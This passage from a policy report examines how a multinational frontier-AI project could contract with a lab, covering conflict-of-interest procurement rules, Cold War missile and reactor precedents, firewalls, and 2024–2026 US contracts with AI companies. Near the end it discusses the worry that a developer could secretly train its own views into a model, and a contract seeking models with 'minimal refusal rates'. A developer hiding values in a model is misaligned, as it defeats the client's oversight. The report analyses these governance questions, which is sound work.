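Under the proposal, officials could also accept some risk of biased judgment if they could supervise the contractor well enough. They could not accept a contractor's unfair advantage over other bidders on that basis, although the head of an agency could still waive the rules in writing. A joint project that understood the technology less well than its lab would have trouble showing that it could supervise the lab well enough.

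### The rule after the rewrite

The 2025 proposal has not taken effect. Congress ordered clearer conflict rules in December 2022, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the entire Federal Acquisition Regulation. Agencies have been applying the rewritten parts through "class deviations", which are authorized departures from the published regulation, while formal rulemaking continues (George Mason University, *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation*, 2026). Officials left the new conflict definitions out of the rewrite and deferred them to a separate rulemaking (Schwabe, *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27 and 45*, 2025).

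The old conflict rule remains in place, with plainer wording. In *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 9*, Koses (2025) told the General Services Administration's buyers to use the reworded text starting on 3 November 2025. According to Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, the formal proposals issued in 2026 include the part on business ethics but not the part that contains the conflict rule.

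Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 9 Crosswalk* compares the old and new wording. A contractor that gives technical direction on a system, without overall responsibility for building it, may not supply the system or its major components. In one of the rule's examples, a company that advises the Navy on a submarine's powerplant may not sell powerplant parts but may sell the submarine's fire control equipment. A contractor may not evaluate its own bid, or a competitor's, without safeguards. Any ban on later work must end on a set date or after a specific event.

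These provisions protect competition for government contracts and would not stop a lab from selling its own models. They treat the head start a company gains by developing something for the government as unavoidable and fair, so the lab that trained a project's model could compete to run it.

The rule does not cover other transaction agreements, and it would not automatically bind an international body with its own legal identity. Provisions of the rewritten regulation that no statute requires will expire after four years unless officials renew them, according to *Decoding the FAR Overhaul*. The project would therefore have to put its own conflict terms in the contract.

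### The adviser that wanted to build missiles

The ban on advisers supplying hardware grew out of the Air Force's missile program in the 1950s. Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge left Hughes Aircraft in 1953 to start their own company, with money from Thompson Products, which made missile components. Ramo (1999) recalled in *NASA Oral History* that within a week the Air Force secretary called them in to discuss intelligence that the Soviet Union was building an intercontinental missile.

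Both founders of Ramo-Wooldridge served on the committee that studied how the US should respond, and their company handled the committee's paperwork. In February 1954 the committee recommended putting an unusually able group of scientists and engineers in charge of the technical work, and the Air Force gave the job to Ramo-Wooldridge. Officials today would probably see this as a "biased ground rules" conflict of interest, in which a company helps set the terms for work it could later win.

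General Bernard Schriever, who ran the program, had good reasons for choosing Ramo-Wooldridge. The Air Force lacked the necessary engineers and could not match industry salaries. Schriever also doubted that Convair, the aircraft company that had been working on the Atlas missile since 1946, could manage the whole system. Ramo-Wooldridge had almost no other contracts and no factory, so it had little to gain from favoring one design over another, while Convair had less reason to look for faults in its own work. Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers found that a blunt nose cone would stay much cooler on re-entry than Convair's design.

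Convair and other manufacturers complained that Ramo-Wooldridge, which advised the Air Force, would learn their secrets and then compete with them. In February 1955 the Air Force barred the company from making hardware. But by Ramo's account, he had his board's approval to buy land and start building spacecraft factories before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. His company was still advising the Air Force at the time.

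In 1958 Ramo-Wooldridge merged with Thompson Products to form the company later known as TRW, and a subsidiary, Space Technology Laboratories, took over the advisory work. Rivals still accused TRW of having an unfair advantage despite internal barriers between the parent company and its subsidiary, according to Astronautics Now, and TRW disliked the limits on what it could bid for.

A House committee acknowledged in 1959 that the early missile program had succeeded, but said the subsidiary would have to become a nonprofit to keep working with the Air Force. The subsidiary chose to remain a business, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’—Who’s Got a Better Way?* (1961) recounts, so the Air Force sponsored a new nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation, in June 1960. The Los Angeles Times' *Aerospace Corp.: Profile Low, Power Great* reports that Ramo said he had suggested the idea, partly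 to free his company from the restrictions. TRW went on to build spacecraft, including Pioneer 10, the first to fly past Jupiter.

The Air Force had used the same remedy in 1948, when it moved the RAND research group out of Douglas Aircraft and into a nonprofit because of similar worries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *High Tech Trailblazers*.

Jensen's *The Nonprofit Aerospace Corporation as Third Party Systems Architect-Engineer* describes how the new Aerospace Corporation worked. It had no contracts with the manufacturers it directed, but their contracts with the Air Force required them to answer Aerospace's requests for information and accept its technical direction. Aerospace could not change a contract's price or specifications, so any direction that would change either became a formal, numbered directive. It promised to protect manufacturers' trade secrets as carefully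 as its own, but would pass them to the government if required. Employees in sensitive posts had to disclose their outside interests. The corporation had no shareholders, and it risked losing its tax exemption if it went into commercial business.

Jensen was Aerospace's general counsel, so his statement that industry had received these policies well should be discounted somewhat. Besides relying on Aerospace's nonprofit status, the Air Force had a 1961 policy that opened the corporation's accounts to inspection and required it to consult the Air Force before working for anyone else.

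Critics brought down the Ramo-Wooldridge arrangement without having to prove that the company had misused a secret. An adviser needs honest information from its clients' suppliers, and these suppliers had reason to withhold it from a company that might become a competitor. A frontier lab reviewing a rival's work for a joint project would meet the same reluctance, even if its reviewers were honest.

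### Airliners, power stations and rockets

Missiles had no civilian buyers. Other contractors have turned government work into products for ordinary customers, sometimes to the government's benefit.

Boeing spent about $16 million of its own money on a prototype, first flown in July 1954, for both its jet tanker and its 707 airliner. The public had paid for much of the underlying knowledge, because the swept wings and the engines hung beneath them came from Boeing's B-47 and B-52 bombers. Korean War taxes on excess profits also meant that much of the $16 million would otherwise have gone to the Treasury. The Air Force soon ordered tankers, and in 1955 it let Boeing build airliners at the same government-owned plant in Renton, Washington, in return for rent.

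The Air Force eventually bought more than 700 of the tankers. Work on the airliner does not seem to have delayed them, since the first tankers reached their crews in 1957, more than a year before the 707 carried paying passengers. The government got rent and a producer that could spread its overheads over more aircraft. The main loser was Douglas, which had to develop its competing DC-8 without a tanker order.

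Westinghouse had a more direct route from government work to civilian sales. The government paid it to develop the pressurized water reactor for the submarine *Nautilus*. In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission asked Rickover to build a civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, with the same type of reactor. The government paid for most of the reactor, while a local utility, Duquesne Light, provided the site, the turbine plant and $5 million toward the reactor. The station began operating in December 1957. Westinghouse then sold pressurized water reactors to utilities through a separate commercial division.

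General Electric got less technology from its own naval work. The sodium-cooled reactor it developed for *Seawolf* did not lead to a commercial product, and the boiling water reactor it sold instead drew more on experiments at Argonne National Laboratory, which another contractor ran. But General Electric had engineers with reactor experience, and it spent its own money developing the design.

In return, the public got a great deal of published knowledge. The government released technical reports on Shippingport and let utility engineers train there, and two other American manufacturers later sold reactors of the same type. The naval program gained from having more suppliers, though the commercial business also competed with it for engineers. Keeping Bettis and Knolls for Navy work limited the harm from that competition. Civilian customers may have benefited less. Water-cooled reactors became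 standard partly because the government had already paid to make them work in submarines, although nobody had shown that they were the best choice for power stations.

SpaceX kept the designs for the Falcon 9 rocket and the Dragon cargo capsule, although NASA helped fund their development. From 2006 NASA paid the company $396 million, and SpaceX and its investors put in somewhat more. NASA paid only when the company reached agreed milestones. NASA estimated in 2011 that it would have spent between $1.7 billion and $4 billion to develop Falcon 9 itself, whereas SpaceX reported spending roughly $300 million on the rocket.

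SpaceX's commercial launches helped NASA by spreading the company's costs and exposing faults on flights NASA had not bought. In September 2016 a Falcon 9 exploded on the launch pad with a commercial satellite aboard. SpaceX redesigned the helium tanks that caused the explosion before it first carried astronauts in 2020.

Commercial sales also made SpaceX less dependent on NASA, while NASA came to rely on the company. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with President Trump, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, threatened to decommission Dragon, then NASA's only dependable American craft for carrying astronauts to the space station. He withdrew the threat within hours, but a company that depended on NASA's money could hardly have made it.

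Frontier AI differs from these cases because a lab's commercial model could have nearly all the abilities of the project's model, including the dangerous ones. Civilian sales of 707s and power stations did not give customers the military product, since a 707 couldn't refuel a bomber and a power station couldn't drive a submarine. SpaceX is a closer comparison because NASA and commercial customers use the same rocket, but customers buy a launch and never possess the rocket. A lab could similarly sell access to a model while keeping the weights, which would limit theft but not every kind of misuse.

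### One lab, two customers

The simplest conflict of interest is over computers, which a lab needs for both the project and its commercial business. Suppose a cluster can either train the project's model or serve commercial customers who pay $50 million a week above running costs. If the lab receives a fixed fee, which suits safety, a four-week delay to the project costs it nothing and earns it $200 million. Its managers could cause that delay without lying, by scheduling the project's run after the commercial work or taking a little longer over each decision. The project can prevent this by reserving specific machines and checking the usage logs, because officials can count chips and hours.

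Researchers' time is harder to check. If a researcher who costs the lab $2 million a year spends half the year on a cost-reimbursed project but records 80%, the government overpays by $600,000. The error might be innocent, since someone who solves a problem useful to both the project and the lab's commercial work may not know which one to charge. Assigning each researcher full time to one side would solve the billing problem, but researchers on the two sides could still talk to each other.

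The lab would also face a conflict of interest if it graded the safety of the model it had trained, because a bad result could delay its next payment, damage its reputation and cast doubt on commercial models built with the same methods. The lab's own tests would still be necessary, because its engineers know best where to look for faults, but the decision to release the model should rest on someone else's judgment. A rival lab would have the opposite bias, and the US rule also calls for safeguards when a contractor evaluates a competitor's offer.

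A nonprofit modeled on Aerospace would be a better judge. The contract could require the lab to give the nonprofit's testers access and answer their questions, while a project official kept the power to order changes. The testers would need large computers of their own and regular practice with the newest models, which would be hard to get for an organization with no products. The project could provide both by letting them retrain parts of its model and repeat the lab's experiments. Many qualified people would come from the labs, so the nonprofit would have to require them to sell any shares in AI companies before they started work.

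Forethought's plan would create an even more awkward role, because the project's contractor would be the obvious source of technical advice on whether to approve other companies' large training runs. In giving that advice, the contractor could learn its competitors' plans, help write the limits on them and judge whether they had complied, so all three conflicts would arise in one job. One example in the US rule would bar a contractor that helps an agency process license applications from consulting for the applicants. The joint project should go further and keep its lab out of decisions about other labs altogether.

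### Can a firewall hold an idea?

Firewalls work best for information kept in documents. A company can restrict access to a rival's price list, record who opens it and investigate a suspiciously well-judged bid. But a training method, such as the best order in which to show a model its data, may be short enough for someone to remember. Once the commercial team uses it, an investigator may be unable to tell whether a colleague passed it on, a competitor published it or the team thought of it independently.

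Whether a firewall keeps an idea from the commercial team depends most on how many people know the idea. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance per year of passing it to that team, deliberately or by accident. If 200 people know it, the chance that it stays behind the firewall for a year is about 13% (0.99^200). If 20 people know it, the chance is about 82%. Nobody has measured the 1%, and people's behavior is not independent, but a firewall around a whole research division would be weak even if nearly everyone followed the rules.

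Managers can also have conflicts of interest. A research director who knows that the project abandoned an approach can steer the commercial team away from it without disclosing anything. The same person may sit on the committee that divides computers between the two businesses. The 2025 proposal suggests excluding executives with an interest in an affiliate from the contractor's decisions, and warns that an information firewall may not be enough when an affiliate is involved.

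AI systems could also carry ideas across the firewall. Labs use their own models to write code and analyze experiments. If the lab trained an internal assistant on the project's code or conversations, the assistant could suggest the project's methods to the commercial team without anyone breaking a rule. The project would need its own copy of the assistant, and the lab would have to keep everything that copy learned or recorded out of the training data for its other models.

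A firewall could still be useful for a short time. Frontier methods lose much of their commercial value within a year or so, and a six-month lead may be all the project needs to test a dangerous technique. The project could sensibly limit the most sensitive methods to a few dozen people, bar those people from commercial work for a fixed period after they leave, and assume everything else will leak.

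### Separating, banning or sharing

Beyond a firewall, a joint project could change the lab's business itself in three ways.

| Arrangement | What it would improve | What it would leave unsolved | Cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate subsidiary for project work | Clearer accounts, staff lists and lines of authority | The parent still gains from the project's ideas | Low |
| Ban on frontier training outside the project | Competition for computers, and early use of methods in rival frontier models | The lab still has a stake in how the project's model is judged | High |
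| Sharing commercial profits with the project | The public earns something from methods it paid for | Most of the lab's motives to favor its own products | Moderate |

A subsidiary would make the other safeguards easier to check, but TRW's experience suggests that it would not satisfy rivals by itself. Subsidiary staff who held shares in the parent would still make money when the parent's products did well. The project could ask the lab to pay them in cash or in bonuses tied to the project's work instead, but it might then lose some of the best researchers to the commercial side.

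Profit sharing would barely change the lab's behavior. If the project took 20% of the lab's commercial profits, the four-week delay would still earn the lab $160 million. Profit sharing would also give the client a conflict of interest, because governments would be deciding whether a model was safe to sell while earning money from its sales. Altman's idea of a 5% public stake in AI companies has the same drawback. A flat royalty on methods that began in the project would be safer than a share of all profits. It would still give governments some interest in sales, though, and the two sides would argue about where each method came from.

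Only a ban on outside frontier training would remove the lab's main reason to favor another model over the project's. Ramo-Wooldridge worked under a hardware ban for five years while its founder planned to build spacecraft, so a ban does not change what a company wants. A ban would also cost an AI lab more than it cost Ramo-Wooldridge, because the lab would soon lose customers to competitors with frontier models. Alphabet could absorb that loss much more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic.

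The submarine example in the US rule suggests a narrower ban, under which the lab could keep selling ordinary AI products but not the kind of model the project builds, in this case AI that can automate AI research. If governments had already imposed Forethought's limit on everyone, the lab's rivals could not sell such models either. Otherwise, any lab would find the ban hard to accept, and the project would probably have to settle for reserved computers, outside testers and a small firewalled team.

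Either way, the project could partly compensate the lab for the ban by licensing it to sell access to older project models once the independent testers had cleared them. The project could also end the ban on a fixed date, such as a year after the lab last had access to the project's methods.

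## Frontier AI companies under US government contract, 2024–2026

Since 2024, US defense and energy agencies have tested, bought and adapted frontier labs' models, but no government has yet paid a lab to train a frontier model that the government would own. The Pentagon has also fallen out badly with one supplier over how customers may use its models. These dealings are the best evidence so far of which terms the labs and the government will accept.

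### Testing first, then sales

Several of the earliest agreements covered testing. In April 2024 Anthropic began letting the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) test whether its model, Claude, would reveal nuclear weapons information. In July OpenAI and Los Alamos agreed to study how scientists could safely use AI in a biology laboratory. In August both companies promised the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute access to new models before release. Officials could report their findings, but the companies decided what to release.

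The Defense Department started using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic sold mostly through other companies, including the data analysis contractor Palantir, so it was usually a supplier to the prime contractor.

From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security customers. The fullest public account of how they worked is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts of Anthropic's later lawsuit against the government. Anthropic's policy for these customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited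 lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic could enforce those two limits only through its contract. It controlled the model's training, but once the model was installed, the company could not see what the military typed, alter the model or shut it down. The Pentagon and the cloud companies tested each new version, and the Pentagon decided whether to install it. The Pentagon also took 18 months to vet Anthropic for a Top Secret facility clearance. A classified joint project could face a similar delay with any lab that lacks this clearance.

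In January 2025, OpenAI agreed with the Energy Department to run one of its frontier reasoning models on Venado, a government-owned supercomputer at Los Alamos.

### The prototype agreements of 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies would develop "agentic" workflows, in which an AI system carries out a series of steps by itself, for military, intelligence and office work.

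The government committed far less than the $200 million ceiling, at least to OpenAI. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, an entry in a federal awards database, lists OpenAI's agreement as a fixed-amount prototype deal dated June 2025. The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 at signing, about 1% of the ceiling. By March 2026 it had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised the recorded value by one dollar. The entry would not include any payments made through separate agreements. Even the full $200 million would have given the Pentagon little financial leverage over companies with billions in commercial sales.

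Other transaction agreements are also hard for outsiders to follow. Poulson, a journalist who found a $3.5 million OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command, points out that the main public database of federal spending does not have to include these agreements. DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon whether and how it had checked, before making the awards, that the four companies' models were safe for operational use, and did not get a clear answer.

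Much of what the public knows about the terms comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The news site The Intercept obtained more than 400 heavily redacted pages with help from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and described them in September 2026 in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The pages cover all four agreements and some later amendments. Each company agreed to build prototypes that would improve military advantage, usefulness or decision-making.

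All four agreements also have an information-sharing clause that works in both directions:

- **From the Pentagon to the companies:** test datasets, briefings on military operations and threats, and plans for adopting AI.
- **From the companies to the Pentagon:** access to their best models, briefings on how those models perform and what future ones may do, feedback on the Pentagon's AI strategy, and forecasts of the risks that coming models may bring.

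Google would also brief officials on how adversaries use AI, and engineers and policy staff from all four companies would take part in simulated exercises.

The clause is sensible for a client that knows less about the technology than its suppliers, but it creates two of the conflicts of interest that procurement rules try to prevent. The companies advise on a strategy that will determine what the Pentagon buys from them, and they assess the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the labs' forecasts tend to emphasize the risks that serve their interests. One advantage of the clause is that the Pentagon can compare advice from four competing companies.

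Later versions of the agreements added deliverables, which the government redacted as military or commercial secrets. An amendment to OpenAI's agreement dated 27 February 2026 lets the company place engineers with military commands, including those running operations abroad. Its "System Oversight" section is completely redacted. The documents The Intercept obtained on Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet released those companies' classified-network agreements.

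### The two limits Anthropic kept

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its whole workforce. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its usage limits and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every AI contract.

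Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails to the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate how much AI could learn about Americans from surveillance. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if the Pentagon found its limits on Claude's use unacceptable.

The government held that the military, under elected leaders and the law, should decide how to use its tools. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that Anthropic's concerns were understandable but that the Pentagon had other vendors, none of which would ever have "any veto power" over it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later testified that Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Michael also objected that an Anthropic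 executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer argues that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but that the military cannot base its plans on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system.

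Whether the two limits amounted to a veto depends on how they would have worked. Anthropic had no technical means of stopping a mission. But a commander who was unsure whether an operation counted as "mass surveillance" might have delayed it until lawyers or the company answered. The phone calls Michael described would have given Anthropic a real say in whether an urgent operation went ahead. A contract could have dealt with this by defining the two terms precisely and letting officials act first, with disputes settled afterwards.

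At the 24 February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide its services without the limits. The threats implied both that Anthropic was a danger to national security and that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

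On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

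The Energy Department also enforced the ban, with NNSA telling its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sending the company stop-work orders. Before a court intervened, Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns.

### Two courts, two laws

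Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two laws. The California case concerned a 2010 defense procurement law, the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. The case in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Lin gave three main reasons:

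- **Free speech.** The Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years and given Anthropic a security clearance. It raised the idea of a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public, and its own memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticism.
- **Fair process.** Anthropic had no notice of the evidence against it and no chance to answer before the ban. It could have corrected the memo's central mistake, the belief that it could disable Claude in the middle of an operation.
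- **The limits of the law.** The 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. Lin ruled that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's order to contractors.

By then the government had stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral views into a future one. Lin answered that the same suspicion could apply to any AI vendor, and that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to buy its AI from another company.

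The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law, in a 2–1 decision on 25 September. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that further use of Claude in its systems was a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility and that Hegseth had stayed within the limits of the law and the Constitution. A November 2026 note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

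The two judges in the majority had hinted at this view at oral argument in May. Gregory Katsas worried that the model was still unpredictable, and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, sharply criticized Hegseth's decision at the same hearing.

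The rulings differ partly for legal reasons. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product, so the government did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. The judges also disagreed about how far to trust the Pentagon's predictions. If testing can't reliably reveal what a developer has trained into a model, the government has to trust the developer, and the majority let the secretary decide whether that trust was gone. Lin pointed out that other labs' models are just as opaque, which is a good reason to doubt that opacity alone justified the ban, but a weaker answer to a client that says it has lost trust in one supplier.

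Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the exclusion from Pentagon systems stands, while Lin's ruling covers the wider measures.

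For a lab considering a joint project, the September ruling matters more than the August one. It means a client can respond to a dispute over contract terms by declaring the lab a security risk, and courts may defer to that judgment. The lab could ask for a clause that sends such disputes to arbitration first, but an ordinary contract clause could not take away powers that Congress has given the secretary.

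The Pentagon could ban Anthropic because it had other suppliers. OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on the day the deadline expired. Still, the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, and The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Claude to identify targets in Iran after the ban.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI published parts of its agreement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had refused.

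In the published clauses, the limit on weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could change the rule that the clause relies on. OpenAI says such a change would make no difference because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The text only partly supports that claim, because it gives the exact date of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons but refers to law, regulation and department policy without saying which version applies.

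After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language to their agreement on 2 March that bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon said that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use the service.

OpenAI has stronger technical protection than Anthropic had. Its model runs only in the cloud, and OpenAI operates its own safety systems, including classifiers that look for prohibited uses. OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the users. Anthropic's contract had firmer wording than OpenAI's but left Anthropic unable to see how the military used Claude. In a memo to employees, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". Outsiders can't judge who is right while the government keeps the contract section on system oversight secret.

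### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a released version of OpenAI's agreement, numbered P00003, that lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things the company would deliver. The agreement defines them as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom decline a request.

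The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft. A separate document signed by both sides on 6 February shows that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version P00003. The parties gave these accounts of whether the clause was ever in force:

| Who | Account |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the signed agreement does not contain it |
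| Justice Department lawyer for the Pentagon | First confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew this within hours, and days later said it was not the final version |
| Trevor Tiedeman, Pentagon official | It may have been a draft, but he was not sure what it was or why the Pentagon released it |
| Pentagon spokesperson | The phrase is not in any "active" contract with OpenAI |

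A clerical mistake is the simplest explanation, since both parties deny that the clause took effect and agencies sometimes release the wrong file. But the Pentagon had not produced the correct document by the time The Intercept published its story in September. The spokesperson's use of "active" also leaves open whether an earlier version contained the phrase. The 27 February amendment has a section under the same heading, but its text is entirely redacted. Publishing the version signed on 6 February would settle the question.

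In the rejected draft clause, the Pentagon asked for technical direction over how a model behaves, not just permission to use it. A joint project would routinely give its lab this kind of instruction, though it might ask for more refusals of dangerous requests rather than fewer. A workable clause would have to name the kinds of request and the tests for each, because a single refusal rate counts a refusal to summarize a report the same as a refusal to pick a target.

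### Eight companies on classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator's letter to Hegseth, lists the eight companies: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic was not among them. The agreements allow any "lawful operational use". The Pentagon did not publish the rest of the terms, so it is unclear whether all eight companies accepted the same ones or whether any got the protections OpenAI described in February.

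The Pentagon said it wanted several suppliers to avoid "vendor lock", another name for the hold-up problem. Having several suppliers works well for ordinary use of AI, since an office can switch chatbots in weeks or months. It would work less well for a joint project's main training run, where the client depends on one team's knowledge of a single model. Warren suspected the Pentagon was also using the new deals to press Anthropic into dropping its limits.

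Warren also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model. She gave Hegseth until 20 July to provide the full contracts and explain how the Pentagon chose the eight companies. Congress funds these agreements, but Warren wrote that the Pentagon had told it only that they allow any lawful use. The governments in a joint project would need much more information than that to supervise a lab together.

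### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's largest AI program, by executive order in November 2025 to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with advanced AI. In December the department signed collaboration agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Unlike typical contractors, the companies contribute to the program instead of being paid to carry it out, and by October 2026 they had reportedly given $2.4 billion in tools and computing.

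DuPont worked for a dollar, but the government covered all its costs. The Genesis companies bear their own costs, presumably because scientists try their models on hard problems and they gain access to valuable data and better relations with the government. The program is therefore some evidence that a frontier lab might accept a low fee. But giving away computing time is a much smaller sacrifice for a lab than giving up ownership of its best model, as Forethought's plan would require.

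A donor is also harder to direct than a contractor. The department has no fee to withhold from a company that donates its services, and it can't easily order that company to do more. Officials who depend on donated tools may also hesitate to criticize the donors when later judging their products or awarding paid contracts.

### Informal influence on releases

The government also gained some access to new models outside any contract. On 7 April 2026, less than two weeks after Lin temporarily blocked the ban, Anthropic announced it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic had briefed senior officials from several agencies before giving outsiders access. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. According to news reports in the court record, the White House budget office began preparing rules for agencies that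 wanted to use the model, and the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying it.

Anthropic had strong reasons to consult the government. It was fighting in court over measures that threatened billions of dollars in revenue, and Mythos had capabilities that officials would want both to use and to keep away from adversaries. Briefings before release let officials raise objections while the company could still change its plans. Lin describes cooperation but does not establish that officials changed the timing of the release or the list of users, and nothing in the account suggests that Anthropic needed their approval.

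Informal influence of this kind is quick and takes few resources, and it may be enough when the company and officials agree. It is hard to rely on when they disagree, because nobody has written down what the government may ask for. It also would not help a joint project's other members, since American officials have no duty to share what a lab tells them in a private briefing.

### Applying the control test

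No arrangement since 2024 meets both conditions of Anderson-Samways and Delaney's control test, one on starting and stopping development and the other on acquiring the finished model.

| Arrangement | Does the government start and stop development? | Does it acquire the finished model? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing, from 2024 | No | No, it gets access for tests |
| Claude Gov, from 2025 | No | Partly: the Pentagon chose when to install each version but had to observe Anthropic's limits |
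| OpenAI's model on Venado, 2025 | No | Partly: the model runs on a government machine, but OpenAI still owns it |
| Prototype agreements, 2025 | Only for the adaptations it orders | Not on the terms made public |
| Classified networks, 2026 | No | Partly: any lawful use, though OpenAI runs its own model |
| Genesis Mission | No | No, companies contribute the use of their tools |
| Briefings on Mythos, 2026 | No | No, though some agencies reportedly use it |

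The Pentagon has come closer to meeting the second condition than the first. It controlled a fixed copy of Claude Gov that Anthropic could not change or switch off, so it could have met the second condition if Anthropic had dropped the two limits and let it use the copy wherever it liked. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which might have removed the limits but would not have given the Pentagon control over Claude's training.

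"Mission Models" came nearest to the first condition, because a client that orders a special version of a model can decide whether that version exists. But the company would make it by adapting a general model that it had already trained for its own purposes and could keep selling. To meet the first condition, the contract would have to cover the original training run, which costs far more than the amount recorded for OpenAI's prototype agreement.

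The government's buying power gave it even less control over how AI companies trained their models than over how those models were used. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, but Anthropic kept developing its models and announced Mythos less than six weeks later.

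## Eurofighter, OCCAR and other contracts between groups of states and industry

One cabinet secretary set both the demand and the deadline when the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". In a joint project, the client would be several governments, which would not always want the same thing. European states have bought combat aircraft together for more than fifty years. The best-audited case is the Eurofighter Typhoon, which Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain started developing in the mid-1980s.

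### The Eurofighter chain

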